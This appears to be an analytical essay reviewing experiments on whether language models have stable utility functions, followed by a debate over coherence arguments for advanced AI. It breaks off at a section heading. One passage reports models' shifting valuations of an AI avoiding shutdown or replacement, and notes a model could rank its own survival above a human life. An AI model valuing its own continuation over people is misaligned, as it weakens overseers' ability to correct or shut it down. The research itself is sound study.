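Averaging over both orders of the options matters a good deal to this result. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it can't say "neither". Averaging the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and it improved the fitted utilities' predictions of other choices.

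But if GPT-4o were exactly indifferent, raising the sum to $3,500 should give it a clear preference, as with the job offers in Lisbon and Oslo. The three sums in the example are too far apart to test this.

There is also some evidence that larger models evaluate an outcome before they compare it with anything. Mazeika and colleagues gave the models single outcomes to read and trained a simple formula to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did. This fits the view that the values are stored, but it doesn't show that they would stay the same under a different kind of question, because the training choices all came from one kind.

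### From utilities to exchange rates

To calculate how many American lives GPT-4o would trade for one Japanese life, Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities for different numbers of lives in each country and fitted a curve:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

Going from 1 life to 2 adds as much utility on this curve as going from 100 to 200. The exchange rate comes from finding the quantities at which two countries' curves reach the same height. Suppose that both curves have a slope of 0.5 and that one Japanese life has a utility 1.15 higher than one American life. It then takes e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10, American lives to match one Japanese life. If the difference were 0.80, it would take only about 5. (The slope and the differences are invented.)

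The fitted utilities range from about −3 to 3, so a change of 0.35 would barely change the overall ranking, but in this example it halves the exchange rate. Rates calculated this way are therefore much more sensitive than the ranking to small errors or small effects of context.

Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks mainly test whether the ranking of outcomes is stable. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long excerpts from software projects. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models for which they report the checks. But because the outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, the correlations can be high even if the utilities of similar outcomes move enough to change the tradeoff rates between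 them. None of the checks gave the model a different task to carry out while it chose.

Changing the kind of answer had a larger effect. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but the utilities didn't predict nearly 40% of the answers.

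GPT-4o's tradeoffs between money now and money later may change over time. Its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, where value falls quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. An agent with such a curve might prefer $1,000 now to $1,150 next month, but prefer $1,150 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. A year later, it would prefer the $1,000 instead. Mazeika and colleagues did not test for this reversal, because every question included the option of $1,000 immediately.

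### Few cycles

Mazeika and colleagues estimate that the probability of circular preferences among three outcomes is below 1% in the largest models. It would be 25% if a model chose by tossing coins.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles that psychologists had used to look for cycles in people's preferences. One set runs in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have such similar odds that a person might choose between them by the prize, but choose between the first and last by the odds, which would produce a cycle. The models made 60,000 choices in six formats, with the odds as fractions or percentages and the prizes written in three ways.

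Because the models didn't always give the same answer, Song and colleagues used two probabilistic versions of transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. The mixture model assumes that on each occasion the model draws one of several transitive rankings at random and follows it. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so the choice shares must satisfy this condition:

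P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Song and colleagues ran 600 tests, one for each combination of transitivity version, language model, set of gambles and format. They counted a violation if the choices favoured an unrestricted statistical model by a factor of more than about three. They found 11 violations, ten of them against the mixture model. All 11 occurred in post-trained language models, seven of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model.

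These conditions are weaker than the logistic formula. The choice shares from Mellers's three gambles don't fit the logistic formula, but they satisfy both conditions, since 0.59 + 0.72 − 0.51 is only 0.80. A model with no preferences can also pass. If it always picked whichever gamble came first, averaging over both orders would give every gamble 50%, which is consistent with both versions of transitivity. This may partly explain why the base models showed no violations, so their results aren't good evidence that post-training makes preferences less orderly.

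### Improving an option one step at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. A model that really prefers one outcome to another should also prefer an improved version of the first to the second. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which produced seven-step "value ladders". In a made-up example, a ladder about a holiday flat might run from one with a leaking roof to one in perfect condition. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders.

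Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations of language models, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two configurations. When a question offered two steps of the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as a different outcome about money or health, and asked each question 20 times. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each made up of seven choice shares.

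Suppose a model chooses the seven flats, from worst to best, over a free cruise in 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of trials. The curve never falls, so it passes. If the fifth share were 45% instead of 65%, the curve would fail, because the model would choose a better flat less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of curves passed. (That average includes a base model for which there is no figure on the direct comparisons. Without it, the average is 62.8%.)

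A model with a fixed ranking can still fail this test because of random variation in its answers. With 20 answers per step, each answer moves a share by 5 percentage points. If the model's true chances of choosing the seven flats were exactly those in the passing curve, and its answers were independent, at least one share would still fall from one step to the next more than half the time.

Ajayi and colleagues reduced this variation by running the models at temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Repeated answers should then mostly agree, so independent noise probably explains only a small part of the failures. But each step is also worded differently, and a phrase that makes one step sound slightly worse than intended will do so in every repetition. Testing several paraphrases of each step would show how many of the falls come from such phrases.

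Shubatt and Yang's account of difficult comparisons would also predict a gap like the one between 97.3% and 59.5%. Two steps of one ladder differ in only one respect, while a flat and a cruise differ in many. A model could have a fixed ranking of flats and still make more errors when comparing them with cruises.

Most of the failures seem to be small dips in a rising curve. The best-fitting curve that never falls usually matched the observed shares well, with an average R² of 0.93. For 95% of ladders, knowing the step also helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had left out of the analysis. The models therefore respond to improvements, but not reliably enough to keep all seven steps in order.

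The test can also be too lenient. A model that chose the cruise every time would have seven shares of 0% and pass, whether or not it cared about the condition of the flat. This affects how we should interpret the gains from reasoning:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on | Curves with a reliable trend, reasoning off | Curves with a reliable trend, reasoning on |
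|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

With reasoning on, more curves passed in five of the six models, but in all six, fewer curves had a reliable trend. Reasoning may have made the models more decisive, producing more flat curves, which pass automatically. A coherent agent would also have many flat curves, since no holiday apartment is worth a nuclear war, but these curves are little evidence of whether it orders the steps correctly. So some of the higher pass rate may not reflect greater coherence.

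Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one might make its values more coherent, but they did not test this.

The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, 10.1%. This may not mean that post-training creates most of a model's coherence, because the researchers measured the base model differently, using the probabilities it gave to each answer. If they left these probabilities unrounded, a drop from 51.2% to 51.1% would count as a failure, and exactly flat curves would hardly ever occur. Its curves were otherwise close to ones that never fall, with an R² of 0.96, above the average for all the models.

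Ajayi and colleagues also report that models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models are reproducing disagreements in their training text. But only one ladder covered religion and only three covered personal freedom, so the result could easily depend on how Claude wrote those ladders.

### The same choices in a news article and a Reddit post

Every question in the ladder test had the same setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied what the model was doing when it chose. It might be writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or just answering the question. The model reasoned briefly in that setting before picking an option. Across two experiments, five models made over 1.2 million choices.

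In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six tasks, such as judging which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons, well above the rates for two ordinary sources of variation, rewording the question (10%) and changing the temperature (5%).

The other experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, sums of money, rescued animals, and an AI avoiding shutdown. The models compared every pair ten times in each order under all five settings. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each setting and fixed the utility of "no change" at zero.

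The overall rankings were very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But many outcomes moved up or down, and the ratio between two outcomes' utilities often changed considerably. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest ratio in any setting by the smallest. The last column shows each model's median result.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank between at least two settings | Largest ratio divided by smallest, median pair |
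|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

Averaged across the five models, the highest tradeoff rate among the five settings is 2.47 times the lowest. Two settings typically differ by less, a factor of about 1.55. Estimation error alone would push the ratio of highest to lowest above 1, because the largest of five uncertain estimates always exceeds the smallest. The checks on wording and temperature were done on the country rankings, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the 2.47 is error.

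These ratios also differ from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates. If averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, the ratio is 3, but this implies a price of $3 million per life only if utility rises in proportion to money. In Mazeika and colleagues' curves for other goods, utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity.

The ratios also depend on the utility of "no change". If one setting made "no change" more attractive by 0.5 and affected nothing else, the utilities of the life and the money would fall to 2.5 and 0.5, and their ratio would rise from 3 to 5. A single shift in the utility of "no change" could therefore alter every ratio. This would still be an effect of context, but a simpler one than a separate change in the value of each outcome.

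Some of the changes in rank concern AI safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. Mistral Small 4's rankings of outcomes such as an AI's shutdown or replacement correlated at only 0.40 between the two settings that differed most. Both Llama models and Qwen3 ranked those outcomes in the same order every time. A report that a model values its own survival more than a human life may therefore hold for one task but not another.

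It is harder to tell what a model is choosing in these experiments than when it answers a plain question. A model that picks an option for a Reddit post may be predicting what readers would like, or what the user wants to say, even if the outcome it would bring about hasn't changed. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changed the models' preferences or their guesses about what users expect. The difference may not matter much to an evaluator, because either explanation would make a test in one setting a poor guide to another, but it does matter for whether a fixed utility function underlies the model's choices.

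### What a model would pay for a harbour view

A study of hotel bookings gives tradeoff rates in a more familiar unit, money. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told models to book a room for a user and gave them 240 choices, each between two rooms. The rooms differed in price and in six other features, such as the view and access to a club with breakfast and cocktails. The researchers used the logistic formula to estimate a weight for each feature, then divided it by the weight on price to get the model's willingness to pay for that feature.

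They report results for three models. Several smaller models often picked the first room regardless of its features, or seemed to prefer higher prices. The table compares the estimates, in Hong Kong dollars per night, with those from an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. The first row gives fit on a scale from 0, where the features explain nothing, to 1.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
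|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 | |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Harbour view, rooms in reverse order | 193 | 365 | 241 | |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Club access, rooms in reverse order | 1,529 | 1,473 | 725 | |

GPT-4o's choices fitted the formula well, but reversing the order of the rooms tripled its estimated value for a view. The lower estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so chance may explain some of the change. Gemini's estimates were steadier, and rewording the questions affected them least. Llama's estimates varied the most and sometimes became negative.

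Longer descriptions raised the estimates. When Reusens and colleagues stopped mentioning the club's breakfast and cocktails, the estimated value of club access fell by roughly half in all three models. When they added that the harbour view included sunsets and famous people's boats, the estimated value of the view nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. But the longer descriptions also gave the models more information, and a club with free breakfast is worth more than one without it. A longer description with no new facts would better test whether length alone matters.

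Information about the user had the largest effects. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. When an employer was paying and wanted the user to be comfortable, the estimate of what Gemini would pay for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The estimate was so high because it is calculated by dividing by the weight Gemini gave to price, which had fallen almost to zero. An assistant with the fixed aim of serving its user should give price more weight when the user is short of money, so such a shift is not a sign of incoherence.

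The most capable of the three models here was the least sensitive to wording. Among the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to a change of task. Newer models may ignore irrelevant details better and adapt more to the task, but with so few models this is only a guess.

### Good fit without a fixed rate

Choices can fit a utility function well and contain few cycles even when the tradeoff rates are unstable, because researchers usually fit each utility function to choices made in one setting. Suppose the delivery-planning agent scores each route as its minutes plus a weight times its litres of fuel, and takes the route with the lowest score. The weight is 3 when its instructions mention customers first, and 6 when they mention costs first.

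| Route | Minutes | Litres | Total, customers mentioned first | Total, costs mentioned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | 3 | 29 | 38 |
| Ring road | 24 | 2 | 30 | 36 |
| City centre | 40 | 4 | 52 | 64 |
| Coast road | 60 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| Mountain road | 90 | 8 | 114 | 138 |

Under either wording, the agent ranks all five routes without a cycle, and a utility function would predict its every choice. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.9, because only the motorway and the ring road change places. Yet under the second wording, the agent must save twice as many minutes before it will burn another litre. With 500 outcomes that range from a kayak to an asteroid strike, most pairs are much further apart in value than these two routes, so a large change in the rates can leave nearly all choices unchanged.

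A fall on a value ladder is a different failure from a change in tradeoff rates. With either weight, this agent would never prefer the same route with more fuel burnt, so it would pass Ajayi and colleagues' test under both wordings. Conversely, a model could fail that test because it misread particular sentences, even though its underlying rates never changed.

The claim that a model acts on fixed weights therefore requires evidence that its rates stay the same when only the description changes. Good fit and few cycles are not enough, since the delivery agent has both. Evidence against fixed weights must also come from cases where the outcomes are the same. Reversing the order of two hotel rooms keeps the outcomes the same, but replacing a student with a business traveller does not, and it is unclear whether replacing a news article with a Reddit post does. A utility function can fit almost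 any behaviour if it counts the wording as part of the outcome, for example by treating a litre saved for a customer-first manager as a different good from a litre saved for a cost-first one. This can always rescue the claim of fixed weights, but the claim then no longer predicts that the agent will ignore the wording.

A more direct test would give a model the same choices during several tasks and tell it clearly each time that the chosen outcome will happen regardless of the task. Researchers could then fit one utility function to all the choices and a separate one to the choices from each task, and compare how well they predict new choices. They would also need to run each task twice to see how much the estimated rates change when nothing else does. If the shared function predicted new choices as well as the separate ones, most of the apparent change in the rates would be estimation error.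 If the separate functions did clearly better, the model's rates would depend on the task, even if its choices were consistent within each one.

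## Whether constructed preferences count against collapse to a single utility

The usual argument that capable agents will come to act on one utility function concerns what they would lose otherwise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives a version of it in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. (Arbital was a website that explained mathematics and AI theory.) His argument has three premises:

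1. An agent whose preferences don't fit any utility function will sometimes act in ways that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. Strong, general optimization removes such behaviour when a better alternative is easy to find.
3. Very capable agents will have gone through optimization of this kind.

The conclusion is that very capable agents will look to us as if they maximize expected utility. Optimization here means any process that improves the agent, including training by its developers and changes it makes to itself.

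Yudkowsky claims that people won't be able to predict any large inconsistency in such agents. If an inconsistency is simple enough for us to foresee and harmful enough to the agent to matter, the agent should be able to find it and have a reason to remove it. He doesn't claim that the agents will be perfectly consistent, since that would take too much computation.

### A money pump built from a reversal

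Suppose a woman chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but values the $-bet at $6 and the P-bet at $4. A trader can make money from her in three steps:

| Trade | Why she accepts | What she then holds | Her money so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the $-bet for $6 | $6 is her price for it | $-bet | −$6 |
| She swaps it for the P-bet | She prefers the P-bet | P-bet | −$6 |
| She sells the P-bet for $4 | $4 is her price for it | Nothing | −$2 |

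She is back where she started, but $2 poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades. If she is exactly indifferent at those prices, the trader can make each one a cent better for her and still make $1.98.

The money pump works only if she would buy at the prices she names as well as sell at them. People will usually pay less for a bet than they would demand to sell it. If she asks $6 for the $-bet but would pay only $3.50, she ends the round 50 cents richer.

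The trader must also hold her to the prices she named. Tversky and colleagues found that most reversals come from overpriced $-bets, so when the trader offers her the $-bet for $6, she may compare the two and keep her money. A reversal between pricing and choosing is much easier to exploit if the trader controls whether she answers by pricing or by choosing.

An agent whose preferences never run in a circle can still lack a utility function over gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Expected utility rules out this combination, because the second pair is the first pair with every chance of winning cut in half. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky shows how these preferences can lead to a small loss. A coin flip will decide whether you play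 at all, and a switch, which starts on the $1 million, decides which prize you play for. Before the flip, you pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lets you play, you face the first pair, so you pay another penny to move the switch back.

You have paid two cents, and the switch is back where it started. If you had foreseen that you would move it back, you could have left it alone and kept the two cents.

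### Waste without a trader

An agent can also lose out when nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator called Robert who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Suppose he pays for a treatment that costs $1 million per life saved and turns down one that costs $500,000. He could save more lives by moving the money. To save as many as possible, he has to act as if he had put a single price on a life, even if he never thinks of one. (Programmes too big for the remaining budget are an exception.)

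The same reasoning applies to the delivery-planning agent. When its instructions mention customers first, it burns an extra litre of fuel only if doing so saves at least three minutes. When they mention costs first, it requires at least six. On Monday, with customers first, it burns a litre to save four minutes. On Tuesday, with costs first, it refuses to burn a litre to save five. Over the two days it has burned one extra litre and saved four minutes, when the opposite decisions would have saved five minutes for the same fuel.

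I think this is a better argument for fixed tradeoff rates than the money pump, because it doesn't require a trader who exploits the agent and it applies to agents that make many small decisions. But it assumes someone cares about the totals. If two managers wrote the instructions and each got the tradeoff they wanted, the agent may have wasted nothing from either manager's point of view.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives an example of an AI wasting its owner's money in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). The owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and her AI then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be entirely consistent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays. In that case it has no internal conflict to resolve, but its owner still has a reason to change it.

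### Capable people who still reverse

One argument against collapse to a single utility is that people are capable and still reverse their preferences, so capability doesn't require a single utility function. The forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* similarly challenges those who expect advanced AI to maximize one fixed utility function to explain why people and other animals, which also operate in rich environments, don't.

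The human evidence is a good reply to the claim that an agent can't be capable without a utility function, but Yudkowsky doesn't make that claim. On Arbital, he describes preference reversals as a common laboratory finding that reflects the shifting balance of human drives. He also allows that someone might build a capable but predictably inconsistent agent by running fixed algorithms with enormous computing power and preventing the result from modifying itself or building other agents. His prediction is about strongly optimized agents. To use the human evidence against it, we need to know what happens when reversals cost people money.

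Seeing the loss may not be enough to remove the preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had three times chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. But he most recently priced the safer bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein talked him through one round of the money pump, which left him 149 points down. He saw the problem immediately and joked about his own reasoning.

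He learned from the pump that his answers conflicted, but not which of them was wrong, and he then struggled to find one he wanted to change. He could have priced the long shot at 399 points or less, but he thought it was worth more. He could also have switched his choice to the long shot, but he said he wouldn't be happier playing it.

Someone with circular preferences over three pizza toppings can stop losing money by adopting any of the six possible rankings. Pressure to avoid losses may therefore push an agent towards some consistent ranking without determining which one. Yudkowsky accepts this about money pumps in general.

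### What people learn from losing money

Economists have studied arbitrage against people whose preferences reverse since at least 1985, when Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien wrote *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. It would be more informative here to know whether people who stop reversing on the bets that cost them money also stop on new bets.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put participants through a cycle of losing trades when their choices and prices conflicted. According to the summary by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, participants who faced the same bets repeatedly soon gave answers that nobody could exploit. They also did better on new pairs of bets.

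Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson carried over to questions where nobody could exploit a reversal, even when those questions were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering their valuations of the $-bet.

These results seriously weaken the simple counterargument. Grether and Plott had tried and failed to eliminate reversals, but reversals declined quickly once each one led to an obvious loss, as the second premise of the coherence argument predicts.

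It is less clear what people had learned. They might have started to price bets using the ranking behind their choices, or they might just have learned to put lower prices on long shots. Loomes and colleagues describe a later study by Cherry and Shogren, in which exposure to money pumps also reduced people's valuations of long shots outside preference reversal tasks. This fits the second explanation well, but it also fits the first if people generally overprice long shots and had corrected that mistake.

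An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by exploiting people's reversals on gambles and then testing them on choices without a long shot, such as the road-safety programmes. People should reverse less often on those choices if they had learned to be consistent, but not if they had learned only about long shots.

Cherry and Shogren also got these effects by teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples, so nobody lost any money. This supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that an advanced agent could recognize the general pattern without suffering every loss. But some participants may have worked out what the experimenters wanted.

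Chu and Chu also compelled people to make the losing trades, whereas people outside the laboratory can refuse. Loomes and colleagues point out that people rarely meet an undisguised money pump except in a confidence trick, and that they probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring offers from strangers at the door. Someone who follows such a rule can have many inconsistent preferences without losing much money.

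### Whether markets uncover preferences that people already had

In 1979, Grether and Plott suggested that choices "may result from principles which are of a completely different sort" from the accepted ones (*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*). By 1996, Plott was defending the discovered preference hypothesis, which is more favourable to standard economics. It holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but make mistakes in unfamiliar tasks, and that practice, feedback and incentives help them discover what they want. If Plott is right, reversals are common among beginners and are weak evidence about experienced agents.

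Some evidence supports him. In *The Market*, List and Millimet report a field experiment with more than 800 people in which market experience made preferences more consistent. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that stable preferences with random errors could explain people's answers once they saw the gambles played out, even if nobody was paid according to the results, but not when the gambles were purely hypothetical. Seeing the outcomes may have let people track how well their choices turned out.

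Loomes and colleagues asked whether ordinary trading would be enough, without anyone exploiting the traders. They start from the idea that a market corrects only errors that cost someone money. Suppose a bet is worth £5 to a woman who bids £8 for it. If the market price is £6, she buys it, loses £1 by her own standards, and should bid less next time. If the price is £4, she gets a bargain, and if it is £9, she doesn't buy, so she has no reason to lower her bid in either case. Experience should therefore correct people whose errors affect what they buy, but leave many other errors uncorrected.

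In their experiment, 175 people bought and sold a $-bet worth £3.42 on average and a P-bet worth £3.24. Each bet came up for sale and for purchase in six rounds, and the median offer in each market set the price. At the end, people chose between the two bets.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic reversals, using selling prices | 49 | 42 |
| Opposite reversals, using selling prices | 10 | 19 |
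| Classic reversals, using buying prices | 39 | 41 |
| Opposite reversals, using buying prices | 10 | 12 |
| Average gap between selling and buying price, $-bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average gap between selling and buying price, P-bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |

Trading reduced the gap between what people would accept for a bet and what they would pay for it, but it hardly affected reversals. With selling prices, total reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61, and the classic kind was still more than twice as common as the opposite kind. Reversals also persisted among people whose offers were within 50p of the market price, on whom market discipline should work best. In the last round, 29% of those sellers showed the classic reversal and 8% showed the opposite one.

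At the average prices, a money pump would have earned roughly 44p in the first round and 46p in the sixth. The trader would sell the $-bet at the average buying price, swap it for the P-bet, and then buy the P-bet at the average selling price. Many participants preferred the $-bet and would have refused the swap, so these figures aren't what the trader would make from a typical person. But six rounds of trading had not narrowed the price gap that the pump relies on.

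An earlier market experiment gave Plott's view more support. James Cox and David Grether found in 1996 that reversals became less common and less lopsided over repeated auctions. Loomes and colleagues suspect that this was partly because people tend to move their offers towards the last market price, even when it tells them nothing about what a bet is worth to them. In these auctions, the market price was the second-lowest asking price, so it pulled most people's asking prices down. The pull should be strongest for $-bets, because people are less sure what those are worth. Under these auction rules, reversals could therefore decline even if people learned nothing about their own preferences.

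Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler held repeated auctions for coffee mugs, with ten people in each. When the second-best offer set the price, buyers raised their offers and sellers lowered theirs, as we would expect if both were discovering the mug's true value. When the ninth-best offer set the price, buyers lowered their offers and sellers raised theirs. If people were discovering their own values, changing the auction rule shouldn't have reversed the direction in which their offers moved.

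### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described "coherent arbitrariness" in 2003. They asked students whether they would buy products such as wine and computer accessories at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered far more than students with low ones, yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two similar products. Loomes and colleagues note that such arbitrary numbers kept affecting valuations in repeated markets.

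In an invented example, one student has a low number and offers $12 for an ordinary bottle of wine and $18 for a better one, while another has a high number and offers $24 and $36. Both would pay 50% more for the better bottle, and a trader who dealt with either student in wine alone would find no cycle to exploit. But if their numbers had been swapped, each might have offered the other's prices.

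Passing a test of consistency therefore doesn't show that a person had a value before the experimenter asked for it. Plott's account requires that prior value, because people can't discover a preference that wasn't there. The prediction of collapse to a single utility doesn't require it, since the prediction would still be correct if an agent made up its tradeoff rates from whatever its early training happened to emphasize and then kept them forever.

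A preference can be constructed and then stay fixed. The evidence that people construct preferences therefore counts against collapse to a single utility only if people keep constructing new preferences that differ from their earlier ones, even after the differences have left them worse off.

### Gaps in a ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of several critics Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, objects to the first premise, arguing that no theorem shows that every agent without a utility function can be exploited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but it doesn't address what happens to agents with other preferences. Money pumps do concern losses, but they aren't theorems, because they rely on assumptions about how the agent will trade.

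Yudkowsky partly concedes this. In the 2017 Arbital article, he describes his demonstrations as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He suggests that the real argument for expected utility is a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald. Thornley replies that Wald's theorem assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent needs complete preferences.

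The objection is strongest when applied to completeness. Suppose a man has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and can't rank them, even when the Oslo employer adds €500. He holds the Oslo offer with the €500 and swaps it for Lisbon, since he doesn't prefer Oslo. He then swaps Lisbon for the Oslo job without the €500, since he doesn't prefer Lisbon either, and ends up with the job he started with but €500 less.

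He can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. Once he has given up Oslo with the €500, he refuses Oslo without it and keeps Lisbon. This doesn't go against his preferences, because he never preferred Oslo without the €500 to Lisbon. Thornley shows that an agent can always follow such a rule without going against its preferences if its definite preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

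The woman with the two bets wants each trade in the money pump when she considers it by itself, at least if the trader makes each price a cent better than hers. She can therefore protect her money only by refusing a trade she would otherwise want. So although I find Thornley's objection convincing about incomplete preferences, it doesn't extend to preference reversals.

Some reversals may begin as gaps, though. Loomes and colleagues discuss the possibility that people have only a rough idea of what a bet is worth and pick a price from a range. Suppose the $-bet seems worth between $3 and $7 to someone, and the P-bet between $3.50 and $4.20. If she has to name a single price for each bet, she might say $6 and $4, which would expose her to the pump. If she could instead refuse any trade inside her ranges, she would buy the $-bet only for less than $3 and sell the P-bet only for more than $4.20.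 Anyone running the pump would then lose money, though she would also miss some good trades.

### Several objectives and shifting weights

Having several objectives is a different matter from having weights that depend on context, and critics of collapse sometimes treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. The delivery agent has two objectives, time and fuel, in every row of this table:

| How the agent trades time for fuel | Does one utility function over time and fuel describe it? | Is it open to exploitation? |
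|---|---|---|
| It burns a litre whenever this saves more than ten minutes | Yes | No |
| It doesn't rank a faster route against one that uses less fuel | No | Not if it follows a suitable rule |
| It requires ten minutes per litre under one wording and four under another | No | Yes, by someone who controls the wording |

(The table sets aside utility functions that count the wording as part of the outcome, since some utility function of that kind fits any behaviour.)

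Preference reversals resemble the third row. Krantz suggested that people have many goals with no common measure, but reversals don't show this, because a gambler who cares only about money can still choose one bet and price the other higher. Conversely, an agent with ten objectives and fixed weights already has a single utility function.

### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace treats coherence as something agents are pushed toward rather than a condition they must meet. An agent and its makers may both want it to stop wasting what it values, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. She doesn't claim to know how strong these pressures are, but they evidently weren't strong enough to make humans coherent over hundreds of thousands of years.

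*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; main author Grace) lists conditions an agent would probably have to meet before it corrected its own inconsistent preferences. It would have to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make the problem a priority, see the loss as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its preferences. Similar conditions apply to its developers if they make the correction.

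The student in Lichtenstein's interview met few of these. He didn't notice the inconsistency until she pointed it out, no money was at stake in the conversation, and although he could have changed his answers, he couldn't make himself like the other bet.

A money pump gives an agent with inconsistent preferences a reason to change them only if the agent cares more about where it ends up than about the individual trades. This is an extra assumption about the agent's motivation, because the agent could instead decide that the lost money was a fair price for a series of trades, each of which it wanted. Most people do seem to care more about the outcome, judging by how many of the men who reversed their preferences in 1971 changed an answer under pressure.

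Software may meet the conditions more easily than people do. Grace imagines an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something worse than the original $5 membership. Nobody set out to exploit the assistant, but a developer who read the record of its purchases would see the mistake and could retrain it, which nobody can do to the student.

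### Where correction could end

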